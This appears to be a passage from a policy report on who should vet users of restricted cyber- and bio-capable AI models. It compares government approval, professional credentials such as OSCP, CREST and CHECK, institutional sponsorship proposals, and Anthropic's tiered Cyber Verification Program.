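In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI used milder language than Altman had used with his staff, saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because the limits kept the best tools from users including "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". It accepted them because it thought they were the quickest way to a wider release.

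The clearest evidence that the Commerce Secretary approved individual users concerns Anthropic. On the same day as the preview, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that exempted certain "trusted partners" from the export restrictions on Mythos 5 and named them in an annex. Semafor reported that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. For GPT-5.6, the reports show that the government approved customers and that Lutnick pressed for wider sign-off, but not that he personally cleared each name.

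The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then gave a "green light" for a broad launch, which took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He approved of government testing provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The process was fairly quick, but outsiders could not judge whether it was fair because neither the criteria nor the customers were public.

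The White House rejected this account of its role. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios. The official said that companies alone choose when to release a model and how widely, cited the disclaimer in the executive order, and called all testing and meetings voluntary. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have the latest models, and the White House gave CNBC much the same answer.

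Both accounts can be largely true. No law required OpenAI to submit its customers' names, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary. But it had just watched the Commerce Department force its closest rival to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress argues that this acted as an implicit threat to every later release. From the other side of American politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly described the result as a de facto involuntary system of preapproval.

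The evidence that the government was approving customers is also stronger than the White House's denial suggests. Some of it comes from anonymous sources, but OpenAI publicly confirmed the government's request. Altman's memo also described customer-by-customer approval to employees who were preparing the launch, and he had little reason to invent a restriction he disliked. For those 13 days, the government probably decided in practice who got access, because it would have been very hard for OpenAI to admit a customer over the government's objection. OpenAI still made the formal decision, so it was difficult for a refused company to know which of them was responsible.

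### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Department of War run it with volunteers from industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). At the launch, the White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported.

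A clearinghouse for reports of software flaws could help with the problem that Anthropic found with Glasswing, where the model discovered flaws faster than people could fix them. If three companies scan the same program, its maintainers may receive three reports of one flaw while nobody scans another program. A clearinghouse can divide the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real and tell maintainers which ones to fix first. A government could plausibly run it because competing companies may not want to share details of unfixed flaws with one another.

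The order's clause on the clearinghouse doesn't mention choosing users, which is a separate task. But one of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could have new models. CNBC also reported that future launches would need explicit approval of each partner, which made the future of Glasswing and Daybreak uncertain.

However, both companies were still choosing users in the autumn, and Anthropic publicly describes a government role only in its highest tier. The CNBC report may be right about the period before a new model's general release, when there are few users and officials have the most influence, but it would be wrong about everyday vetting, most of which developers still do themselves.

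The administration completed the framework for covered models in August. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. The exemption makes practical sense because a list of approved users achieves little once anyone can download the model. But it weakens the argument that a government can bind everyone. An applicant who fails a check for a covered model can use an exempt one instead, and that alternative becomes more useful as open models improve.

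The White House did not publish the framework. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details remained confidential. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on 13 October. Conner wrote that basic matters were still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

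Companies still wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that trusted-partner status might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, because it brings access to the most advanced models before their public release. But companies cannot prepare to meet criteria they have not seen. OpenAI has published its conditions for Daybreak, so applicants can at least read them, though the conditions are open to criticism.

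As of December 2026, the government has the most influence before a powerful model's general release, when developers may give it early access and work with it to choose partners. After release, Anthropic and OpenAI vet most applicants themselves. The government's role depends on an executive order, which a later president could revoke, and on bargaining with companies.

Much of the American criticism is about this weak legal basis, and many critics accept that a government should sometimes restrict a model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the administration should improve its procedures at once, but that only legislation would also bind the next one. The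 Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### A statutory scheme: the Federal Select Agent Program

The United States already has a law of this kind, under which it vets individuals for access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program controls those that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. Congress gave the programme most of its present powers in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly, using a published list of agents.

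A laboratory must register before it can hold anything on the list, and unregistered possession is a crime. The laboratory appoints a responsible official and submits the name of each person who needs access. Those people send their details and fingerprints to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. The FBI passes its findings to the health or agriculture department, which grants or refuses access. The government therefore checks each scientist individually, whereas the trusted-partner list names organisations.

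The law requires the departments to refuse several groups, including people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful users of controlled drugs and people who are in the country illegally. They must also refuse anyone dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces, anyone a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. They may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power, which lets officials use secret intelligence under a public rule.

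Applicants can predict the likely result from these criteria. If Chebet took a job at a registered American laboratory, her Kenyan nationality would not disqualify her, because Kenya is not on the terrorism list. The criteria can also be crude, since they can exclude a careful scientist over an old conviction for tax fraud or admit someone with a clean record and bad intentions. For the most dangerous agents, the programme therefore also requires the laboratory to assess each person's suitability and to keep watching for problems after access begins.

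Approval lasts for up to three years, then requires a new check, and the government can revoke it sooner. Someone who is denied access or loses it may appeal in writing within 180 days. The department's decision on the appeal is final within the government, so the person can then go to court. Officials may withhold sensitive evidence from the applicant, which limits the applicant's ability to answer the case, but they can show it to the judge, who can examine it.

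The FBI rarely finds a reason to refuse an applicant, and in the programme's early years fewer than one in a hundred failed the check. This figure is hard to interpret. The rules could be keeping out many more people than the FBI refuses, because laboratories put forward people they have already hired, and those who know they are ineligible may never apply. But the figure would also be this low if the databases missed most of the dangerous applicants.

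Congress could not simply copy the programme for AI. The programme covers thousands of people at a few hundred institutions, and fingerprinting the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic expects for advanced cyber tools would take a much larger operation. The departments also need only review the list of agents once every two years, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

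But a law could fix the grounds for refusing a person and leave the capability threshold to an agency that can change it quickly. There is also much less reason to keep the grounds for refusal secret than the threshold. Publishing the NSA's test might help an adversary, but telling a rural hospital what it must show to become a trusted partner would reveal nothing about how the NSA measures a model.

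## The case for professional bodies, research institutions and credentialing services

Under delegated vetting, AI developers would rely on checks that other organizations already make instead of making their own. Security testers sit exams to prove their skill, universities check the scientists they hire, and specialist firms compare people's faces with their passports. These organizations often know more about an applicant's field than a developer or a government official does, and they don't sell AI models or face elections. But few of them try to find out whether an applicant means harm.

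### Identity, skill and responsibility

An outside body can confirm who an applicant is, certify what they can do, or take responsibility for them. Identity services such as Persona confirm that a document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Skill certificates show that the holder has passed a test. An employer or university that sponsors an applicant risks its own access or reputation.

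None of these can replace the others. A criminal may have excellent technical skills, and a university may sincerely vouch for a scientist whose plans it doesn't know. A sponsor at least sees the person work for months or years, whereas an exam board usually loses track of candidates after certifying them. Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, could prove her identity and pass an exam, but she has no sponsor. Anthropic and OpenAI generally reserve their most permissive cyber tiers for organisations, so lacking a sponsor limits her more than lacking a certificate would.

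### What the main cybersecurity credentials test

Anthropic accepts several industry credentials as evidence for Red Team Access, including OSCP, CREST and CHECK, which test quite different things.

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a certificate in penetration testing awarded by OffSec, a training company. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a simulated network, under supervision. Three machines stand alone, and the other three share a system that companies use to manage accounts. Candidates start on that system with a username and password, as an intruder with stolen login details would. They then have another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat every step. They need 70 points out of 100 to pass.

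OffSec awards the certificate "without prerequisites" to anyone who passes. Its exam guide doesn't mention a criminal record check or any question about how candidates plan to use their skills, so the certificate is strong evidence of ability but doesn't indicate intent.

OffSec also bans AI chatbots from the exam, so people who pass can break into at least some networks without a model's help. Developers therefore have a reason to consider skill even when they can't judge intent, because a restricted model adds less to a skilled attacker's abilities than to a novice's. However, it might still let the skilled attacker hit many more targets in the same time.

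According to its *Code of Conduct* (2024), CREST accredits companies that have passed an audit of their quality processes, data handling and technical methods, and have shown that their staff are competent. Those staff don't need CREST's own qualifications, according to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*. Companies must ensure "appropriate vetting" of their employees, but the code doesn't define the term, and CREST accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of companies' claims in their applications. CREST assesses companies when they join and then gives them a "lighter touch" renewal each year. Accreditation helps an AI developer judge how a company works, but the developer still has to trust the company to have checked the employees who would use the model.

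CHECK is a British government scheme, run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for companies that test public-sector and critical systems. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to hold SC-level security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. According to The Cyber Scheme, which helps testers qualify, the clearance involves background checks and vetting by the government's security services. The NCSC also checks companies and their officers for certain convictions, such as fraud, and samples companies' work at random during the year, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024).

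The professional titles cover ethics as well as skill. The testing firm Pen Test Partners reports in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* that testers now face an assessment of their professionalism and ethical conduct. But the UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard for Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) leaves it to registered individuals to uphold the ethical standard. Under the Council's *Contextualisation Security Testing* (2023), candidates can earn a title through an exam or attestation by an organisation that has signed a code of conduct or ethics.

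| Credential | Who holds it | What it tests | Check on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | An individual | Breaking into a simulated network and documenting the attack | None in the exam guide |
| CREST accreditation | A company | Processes, data handling, methods and staff competence | Left to the company |
| CHECK | A company with approved testers | Testers' competence, testing methods and samples of real work | Security clearance for every tester, plus some checks on the company |

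CHECK comes closest to examining intent, but only through security clearance, which comes from the state, not the profession. The NCSC still warns buyers not to treat CHECK membership as a guarantee that a company is "risk-free from a security perspective".

A recent American case shows that a security job can be poor evidence of a person's honesty. Between April and November 2023, three security professionals attacked American organisations with the BlackCat ransomware, and one victim paid them about $1.2 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin worked for the firm DigitalMint, while Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims,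 and he told the BlackCat gang how much his clients' insurance would cover so that it could demand more. Martin and Goldberg each received a four-year prison sentence in May 2026. All three would have looked like good candidates for access to a restricted defensive model, and an employer that vouched for them would have been wrong.

### NTI's proposal: stricter checks for riskier tools

The cybersecurity credentials existed before anyone needed to vet users of AI models. In biology, two proposals from early 2026 were written specifically for AI tools and describe what users should have to show to get access.

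The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, published the first, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), in January. It draws on interviews and a workshop with biosecurity experts and people who build or fund such tools. Its principle is that the riskier a tool is, the more closely its users should be checked.

A developer first places its tool at one of four risk levels by considering how someone could misuse it, for example to make a toxin more harmful. The level goes up if the developer trained the tool on new experimental data, or if the tool can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

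The developer then decides how to provide access. Users who download the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. If users send requests to a hosted copy instead, the host can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello therefore let the host apply the checks required for a download one level down.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may use a hosted copy | Who may download it |
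|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |
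| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool |

Finally, someone has to verify the users. To use the hosted gene-therapy tool, a scientist might need only a working email address and a connection to a relevant institution or group. To download it, the scientist would also have to show a government ID or speak to a reviewer by phone or video, and provide evidence of being part of the scientific community, such as publications. For a high-risk download, the reviewer would also check the project's funding or institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knew the plans.

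This approach saves effort because many biological tools pose little risk and need no vetting. It also lets scientists use a fairly risky tool without giving them a permanent copy. Its weak point is the first step, because a developer that wants many users has a reason to choose a low risk level, and all the later checks depend on that choice. Carter and Butchello would ideally like biosecurity experts to take part in the assessment, but they accept that many developers can't get that help.

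They also acknowledge that some developers would struggle to maintain even the simple checks, particularly at institutions with little money or high staff turnover. They suggest that shared platforms could host tools and vet users for many developers. A research funder could run one for the scientists it supports, since it already knows their projects. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools.

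The platforms would make this delegated vetting, because a developer that follows the NTI framework on its own servers, with its own reviewers, still decides privately who gets access, even if it uses better rules. But platforms would be expensive to run, and some foreign scientists might find it difficult to join one run by the US government. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

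### "Know Your Scientist": institutions that answer for their researchers

The second proposal gives universities and other research institutions a much larger role. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. They would therefore pay more attention to who is asking for the protein, using banks' rules for checking customers as a model.

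A researcher would apply through an institution, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The host (whoever runs the AI tool) would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this. For riskier tools, it could set a higher standard, for example by requiring the institution to have a biosafety committee or a good record of following earlier rules. It would also refuse anyone on certain government lists, such as sanctions and terrorism lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

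Once the researcher had access, the host would screen the tool's outputs for similarities to known pathogens or hazardous functions. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine developer whose designs resemble influenza proteins. The screening would flag them, but a reviewer would see that they fit the stated purpose and let the work continue. The same designs from someone who had claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to closer review.

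The host would also track each user's behaviour over time, because a series of small oddities may matter more than any single output. A person would have to review the evidence before the host suspended anyone. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble could lose access for all its researchers, which would give it a reason to vet them carefully.

The screening can miss a dangerous protein that resembles nothing known, the same technical weakness that led Feldman and colleagues to favour checking users. They accept this weakness and use the screening only to alert human reviewers. Their best idea is to compare the output with the purpose that an institution has endorsed. Without a record of that purpose, the vaccine developer and the supposed mitochondria researcher would look the same to the host.

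Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded government could set up a front institution, that a dishonest scientist at a real university could test the limits slowly enough to avoid notice, and that anyone could avoid the scheme by using an open-weight model. They leave appeals, review times and the exact criteria for trusting an institution to each host. The developer would therefore still decide which universities to trust, even though it would no longer judge individual scientists.

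### What outside bodies do better

Experts in a field can ask questions that a general reviewer wouldn't think of. An experienced penetration tester can tell from a sample report whether its author understood the attack. A biosafety committee can tell whether a laboratory has any use for the virus designs it wants to make. Anthropic and OpenAI could hire such experts, but they would need reviewers for every field, and professional bodies and universities already have many of these people.

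In its *Government statement on the adoption of UK Cyber Security Council standards*, the UK government makes a broader case for professional standards in security. It observes that employers have found it hard to tell whether they have the skills they need, and that engineering and audit solved the same problem with standards and regulated titles. A developer reviewing a stranger's application for access has much the same difficulty.

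Outside bodies are also less exposed to commercial and political pressure. CREST earns nothing when Anthropic sells access to Mythos, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a big customer or keep out Anthropic's competitors. Universities don't take orders from the Commerce Secretary, but American ones depend on federal research money. Feldman and colleagues suggest that funding agencies could make vetting a condition of grants. That would spread the scheme quickly, but a government that disliked a university or a field of research would have more influence over who could use the tools.

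Delegation could save the most work if several developers accepted the same credential. Anthropic and OpenAI check their applicants separately, so someone who wants both companies' models has to apply twice. A portable credential would let that person go through the slow part of vetting once. Each developer could then decide how much to rely on the credential and keep monitoring how the person used its model.

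Britain has something similar for people who work in secure environments, under a standard called BS 7858. BSI, the British standards body, says a screening file can move with an employee to a new employer, but the new employer must still check it. BSI has also dropped character references from the standard because they were too easy to abuse. Any scheme that relies on vouching could be abused in the same way. A university's endorsement is more reliable than a friend's reference only if the university has looked into the applicant and loses something when its endorsement is wrong.

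### Bodies paid by the people they approve

Professional bodies avoid the developer's conflict of interest but have one of their own, because they earn money from the people and companies they assess. CREST's members pay fees and elect its regional councils, and its code forbids them to disparage CREST. OSCP candidates also pay, and Coursera lists one subscription that includes the exam at $2,749 a year. A body that turned away many applicants could lose income to a less strict competitor.

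But these bodies also have a commercial reason to be strict, because a credential that anyone can get soon becomes worthless. This incentive works better for checking skill than for checking intent. Employers notice when certified testers can't do the job, but if a body approves a dangerous person, nobody may notice until an attack occurs, and investigators may never trace the attack back to the approval.

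In one dispute, CREST enforced its rules against a large member, the British security company NCC Group. PortSwigger reported that in August 2020 CREST learned someone had posted hundreds of files online, including notes on its exams and training material from NCC Group. The leak led security professionals to debate how close the two organisations were, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that CREST found some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, and held the company responsible. CREST found no sign that any candidate had gained an advantage. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and pointed out that there was no evidence it had known about or condoned the breaches.

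CREST publicly criticised an important member, which counts against the charge that paid bodies never enforce their rules. But it acted at least six years after the breaches, and only because an unknown person posted the files online. A developer relying on the exam would have wanted to know much sooner.

### Evidence from occupational licensing

Economic research on jobs that legally require a licence, such as medicine and hairdressing in American states, suggests that formal requirements exclude people more reliably than they improve quality. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, a 2015 review by the Obama White House, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it considered, and that most of the evidence on prices pointed to increases. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2020) found that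 customers of an online marketplace for home services paid more in places with stricter licensing rules but were no more satisfied.

Licensing can have better results when mistakes are deadly. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the midwife licensing requirements American states and cities introduced in the early twentieth century cut deaths among mothers by several percent.

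In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Blair and Chung compared workers on either side of state borders where licensing rules differed. They estimated that requiring a licence reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17 to 27%. But licences can help people whom employers would otherwise misjudge. In *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (2018), the same economists found smaller racial pay gaps among licensed workers. Black men benefited from licences that exclude people with serious criminal convictions, because employers could infer that the holder had no such conviction.

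Most of these studies measure how well honest people do their jobs, so they don't show whether credentials would prevent the misuse of AI. The findings on exclusion apply more directly, since exams and fees would put off honest security researchers as they do hairdressers. OSCP is voluntary, but it would work much like a licence if every developer required it. But a good credential could help Chebet by giving a reviewer a better basis for judging her than her nationality or lack of an employer.

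### Researchers with nobody to vouch for them

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria that would, for example, let an applicant without publications give a reasonable explanation of their work instead. One of their interviewees wanted a person to review such cases, because an automated check would probably reject them.

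Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher if it vetted the person and took responsibility for continuing oversight. They suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone would be a sign of risk. That inference is doubtful, because an institution that sponsors an outsider takes on work and could lose its own access, but gains little if the outsider does well. It could easily refuse everyone it doesn't employ, and its refusals would then be no evidence about the people it turned away.

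They also argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design pandemic agents. This argument is persuasive in biology, because scientists need a laboratory to turn most designs into anything useful. It is much less persuasive in cybersecurity, where a person with a laptop can find a serious flaw and report it to the software's maker, as Chebet has done for years. Requiring everyone to have an institution would exclude few legitimate biologists but many useful security researchers.

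The companies that received the researcher's reports would be natural sponsors. They know whether the flaws were real and whether she kept them private until the companies had fixed them. That record is better evidence of her intent than an exam result, because she had chances to misuse what she found. It isn't conclusive, since a researcher could report some flaws and sell others.

### One credential for every developer

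A shared credential also spreads mistakes. If one body wrongly approves a criminal and three developers accept its credential without further checks, the criminal gains access to all three developers' models. Leaked exam answers would weaken vetting at every company that relied on the exam. Anthropic and OpenAI already both use Persona to check identities, so a method of fooling Persona might work at both.

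The opposite mistake, wrongly barring someone, could be worse for that person. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a register of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, to stop them from moving to another platform. One mistaken entry would become a ban almost everywhere, as would a mistaken government decision that binds every developer. Each host would be free to design its own appeals process, and none would clearly be responsible for correcting the shared entry.

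Developers could reduce these risks by accepting credentials from several competing bodies and treating them as evidence rather than automatic approval. They would also need to hear quickly when a body withdrew a credential. CREST's code allows CREST to inform "appropriate third parties" when it suspends or removes a member, and a developer could ask to be one of them.

Most parts of such a system already exist separately. Anthropic will consider certain certificates for testers and accreditations for companies. OpenAI relies on approved organisations to choose who uses GPT-Rosalind. Since 28 July 2026, CREST has offered an additional accreditation for companies that use AI in their services, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026). However, CREST describes it as assurance that companies use AI in penetration testing in a controlled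 and supervised way, which is different from deciding whether they should have a restricted model.

The shared register, the single credential for restricted models and most of the platforms that Carter and Butchello recommend are still proposals. Even if developers adopted them all, Chebet would still need a body willing to examine an individual's record of conduct. CREST accredits companies, OffSec tests only skill, and "Know Your Scientist" would require her to find an institution.

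## The case for dividing the decision among several bodies

Dividing the decision would let developers, governments and professional bodies each do the part they do well. It would also reduce the damage from self-interest. A company that writes the criteria, applies them and hears the complaints may never learn that its criteria were wrong, because nobody else can correct them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case for having independent auditors check developers' safety claims. It argues that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in many industries, and that governments may lack the expertise and agility to do all the checking. Although the proposal covers only the vetting of developers, both reasons also apply to vetting users.

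The steps are also technically separable. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, distinguishes systems that verify identity from those that control what a model will do and those that monitor its use. A contractor can check a passport without being able to change the model, and a developer can monitor a user whose credential someone else issued.

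### Who decides in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme already divides some of the work. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the company created the current version in October 2026 by merging Project Glasswing with an older scheme that loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, so security professionals have good reason to apply.

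Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers and the only one open to individuals, has no default limit on users. Persona, which checks applicants' identities, keeps images of their documents and faces. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company can look at these records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Applicants also describe their security work. Organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, which let programs connect to the model, at least every seven days. Both requirements become stricter on 15 December.

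No outside body has to confirm that a Defense Access applicant is competent or honest. Anthropic decides based on an identity check, a description and a promise. That may be enough for work such as analysing malware, but on Anthropic's Team plan, one approval covers every user in the organisation.

Red Team Access demands more, and the evidence that Anthropic asks for depends on the applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as CREST or CHECK accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), or a recent credit for finding a flaw.
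- A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.
- A company's in-house team needs proof of the company's wider security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. It also has to show its skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

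Outside bodies therefore supply much of the evidence, and Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can verify. But the evidence it accepts varies widely in strength. An established firm can meet the evidence requirement through CHECK, which requires security clearance for every tester, or with a credit for one flaw, which shows only that the firm once found something.

Anthropic comes closest to testing intent by requiring the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks. A firm could attest to this in good faith and still employ someone like Angelo Martino, the ransomware negotiator who helped extort his own clients.

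Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems, such as flight software or power grids, and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Claims Journal reported that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member, but under Anthropic's October guidance, Glasswing members moved into the tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic had picked the first of those members itself in April, so the new joint review mainly affects later applicants.

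Neither side has said who has the final say if they disagree. The government probably has a veto in practice. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the company would be unlikely to admit a power-grid tester over the government's objections. It is less clear whether Anthropic could refuse an applicant that the government wanted it to admit.

Customers also make some of the decisions about access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how an approved organisation's administrator chooses which groups of staff get access. In the two higher tiers, whose caps are 75 and 25 users, the administrator may add only people on the team named in the application. But an in-house team's application has to give only the team's name, leader and approximate size, so Anthropic could approve dozens of people the application doesn't name. The Federal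 Select Agent Program, by contrast, sends each scientist's name to the FBI.

A security firm needs further approval for each service it offers to clients, and a named company officer must sign off on it. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that delivering only a patch or an alert is much safer. Managed services also reduce the number of people who need vetting, and a water company that could never qualify for Red Team Access can hire a firm that does.

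Anthropic still writes the criteria for all three tiers, and its own staff handle complaints, so the programme divides the gathering of evidence more than the decision. Some of the judgements Anthropic keeps are unusual for a software company. In its October guidance, it said that it considers whether somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A security agency would usually know more than Anthropic about the risk of compulsion.

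### A fuller division of the steps

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that individual companies should not decide who gets advanced access, "no matter how well meaning". They point out that no company knows all the technology that critical industries use, so a company choosing alone will leave gaps. Excluded companies also can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships.

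Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give its maker time to fix it. In the early years, some researchers published flaws immediately, some software makers denied the flaws existed, and others treated the researchers as attackers. From the late 1980s, response centres such as Carnegie Mellon University's, and later FIRST, helped turn better practice into shared rules. No single company controlled those rules. Anthropic now accepts FIRST membership as evidence.

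For AI, the Comcast employees want public eligibility criteria, an open application process and agreed consequences for misuse. Existing forums of government and industry would coordinate the scheme without a new licensing system. Eligibility would depend largely on how much harm would follow if an organisation's systems failed. That would favour large infrastructure companies, including Comcast, and do little for an independent researcher like Faith Chebet.

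Putting a public body in charge of the criteria would help applicants only if that body published them. The US government did not publish its framework for covered frontier models, and De Mooy (2026) called the framework "secretive" in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

Credentials raise a different difficulty, at least in biology, because few bodies exist to issue them. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists with institutional oversight. It notes that neighbouring fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes screening software that can connect to a credentialing service, but calls that connection "an integration point rather than a deployed authority",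 meaning that no authority yet issues the credentials it would accept.

A fuller division of the decision could combine these proposals with current practice. The parts marked as illustrations are hypothetical and do not come from any of the proposals.

| Step | Who would take it | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the capability to restrict | A public body, using the developer's tests | Illustration, although the NSA has a similar role for covered frontier models |
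| Writing the criteria | A public body, which publishes them | Partly proposed: Aspen Digital's contributors want public criteria and coordination, but not necessarily one official author |
| Verifying identity | An identity service whose result every developer accepts | Current practice, except that acceptance by every developer is an illustration |
| Judging the applicant's skill and record | Accredited professional bodies and institutions, which issue credentials | Partly proposed: Feldman and colleagues want institutions to vouch for biologists. Public accreditation of these bodies is an illustration |
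| Granting access | The developer, which gives reasons if it refuses someone with a credential | Current practice, except that the duty to give reasons is an illustration |
| Monitoring use and withdrawing access | The developer, which can act immediately | Current practice |
| Hearing appeals | An independent panel that can restore access | Illustration |

Under this arrangement, a professional body could examine the flaws Chebet has reported and give her a credential. Anthropic could still refuse her, but it would have to explain why, and the panel could overrule it. Only the public body could exclude all individuals from Red Team Access, and it would have to defend that rule.

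Developers could reasonably object that they would lose some control over who used a dangerous product, and that the public would probably still blame them if something went wrong. Under the division in the table, they could cut off a suspicious user before anyone else had reviewed the case, which partly addresses this objection.

### Vetoes, duplicated checks and delay

When an applicant needs approval from several bodies, each one has a veto, whereas an applicant who can try three developers in turn needs only one to say yes. If three bodies must all approve, and each independently errs 10% of the time, about 27% of honest applicants would be rejected and only one dangerous applicant in a thousand would be approved. If the bodies tended to make the same mistakes, fewer honest applicants would be rejected and more dangerous ones approved, but requiring more approvals would still generally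 keep out more attackers and more defenders. That trade-off may be worthwhile for testing power grids, but it is much harder to justify for confirming a flaw that someone has already reported.

If each body decided a separate question, two bodies could not refuse an applicant on the same ground. An identity service would decide only whether applicants are who they claim to be, and a professional body would decide only whether their record meets the standard. Applicants would still have to satisfy both. Anthropic also gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application, which limits the damage from a slow or unsuccessful one.

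Anthropic's programme repeats some checks, which adds little unless the second check draws on different evidence. A CHECK company whose testers already hold government clearance must still attest to background checks, and companies with several Claude accounts may need a separate application for each.

Developers could share some findings instead of each checking the same people. The *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes its existing procedures for sharing information about potential attackers, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate models. Extending these procedures to approved users who abused their access would be a fairly small step, though one developer's mistakes would then spread to others.

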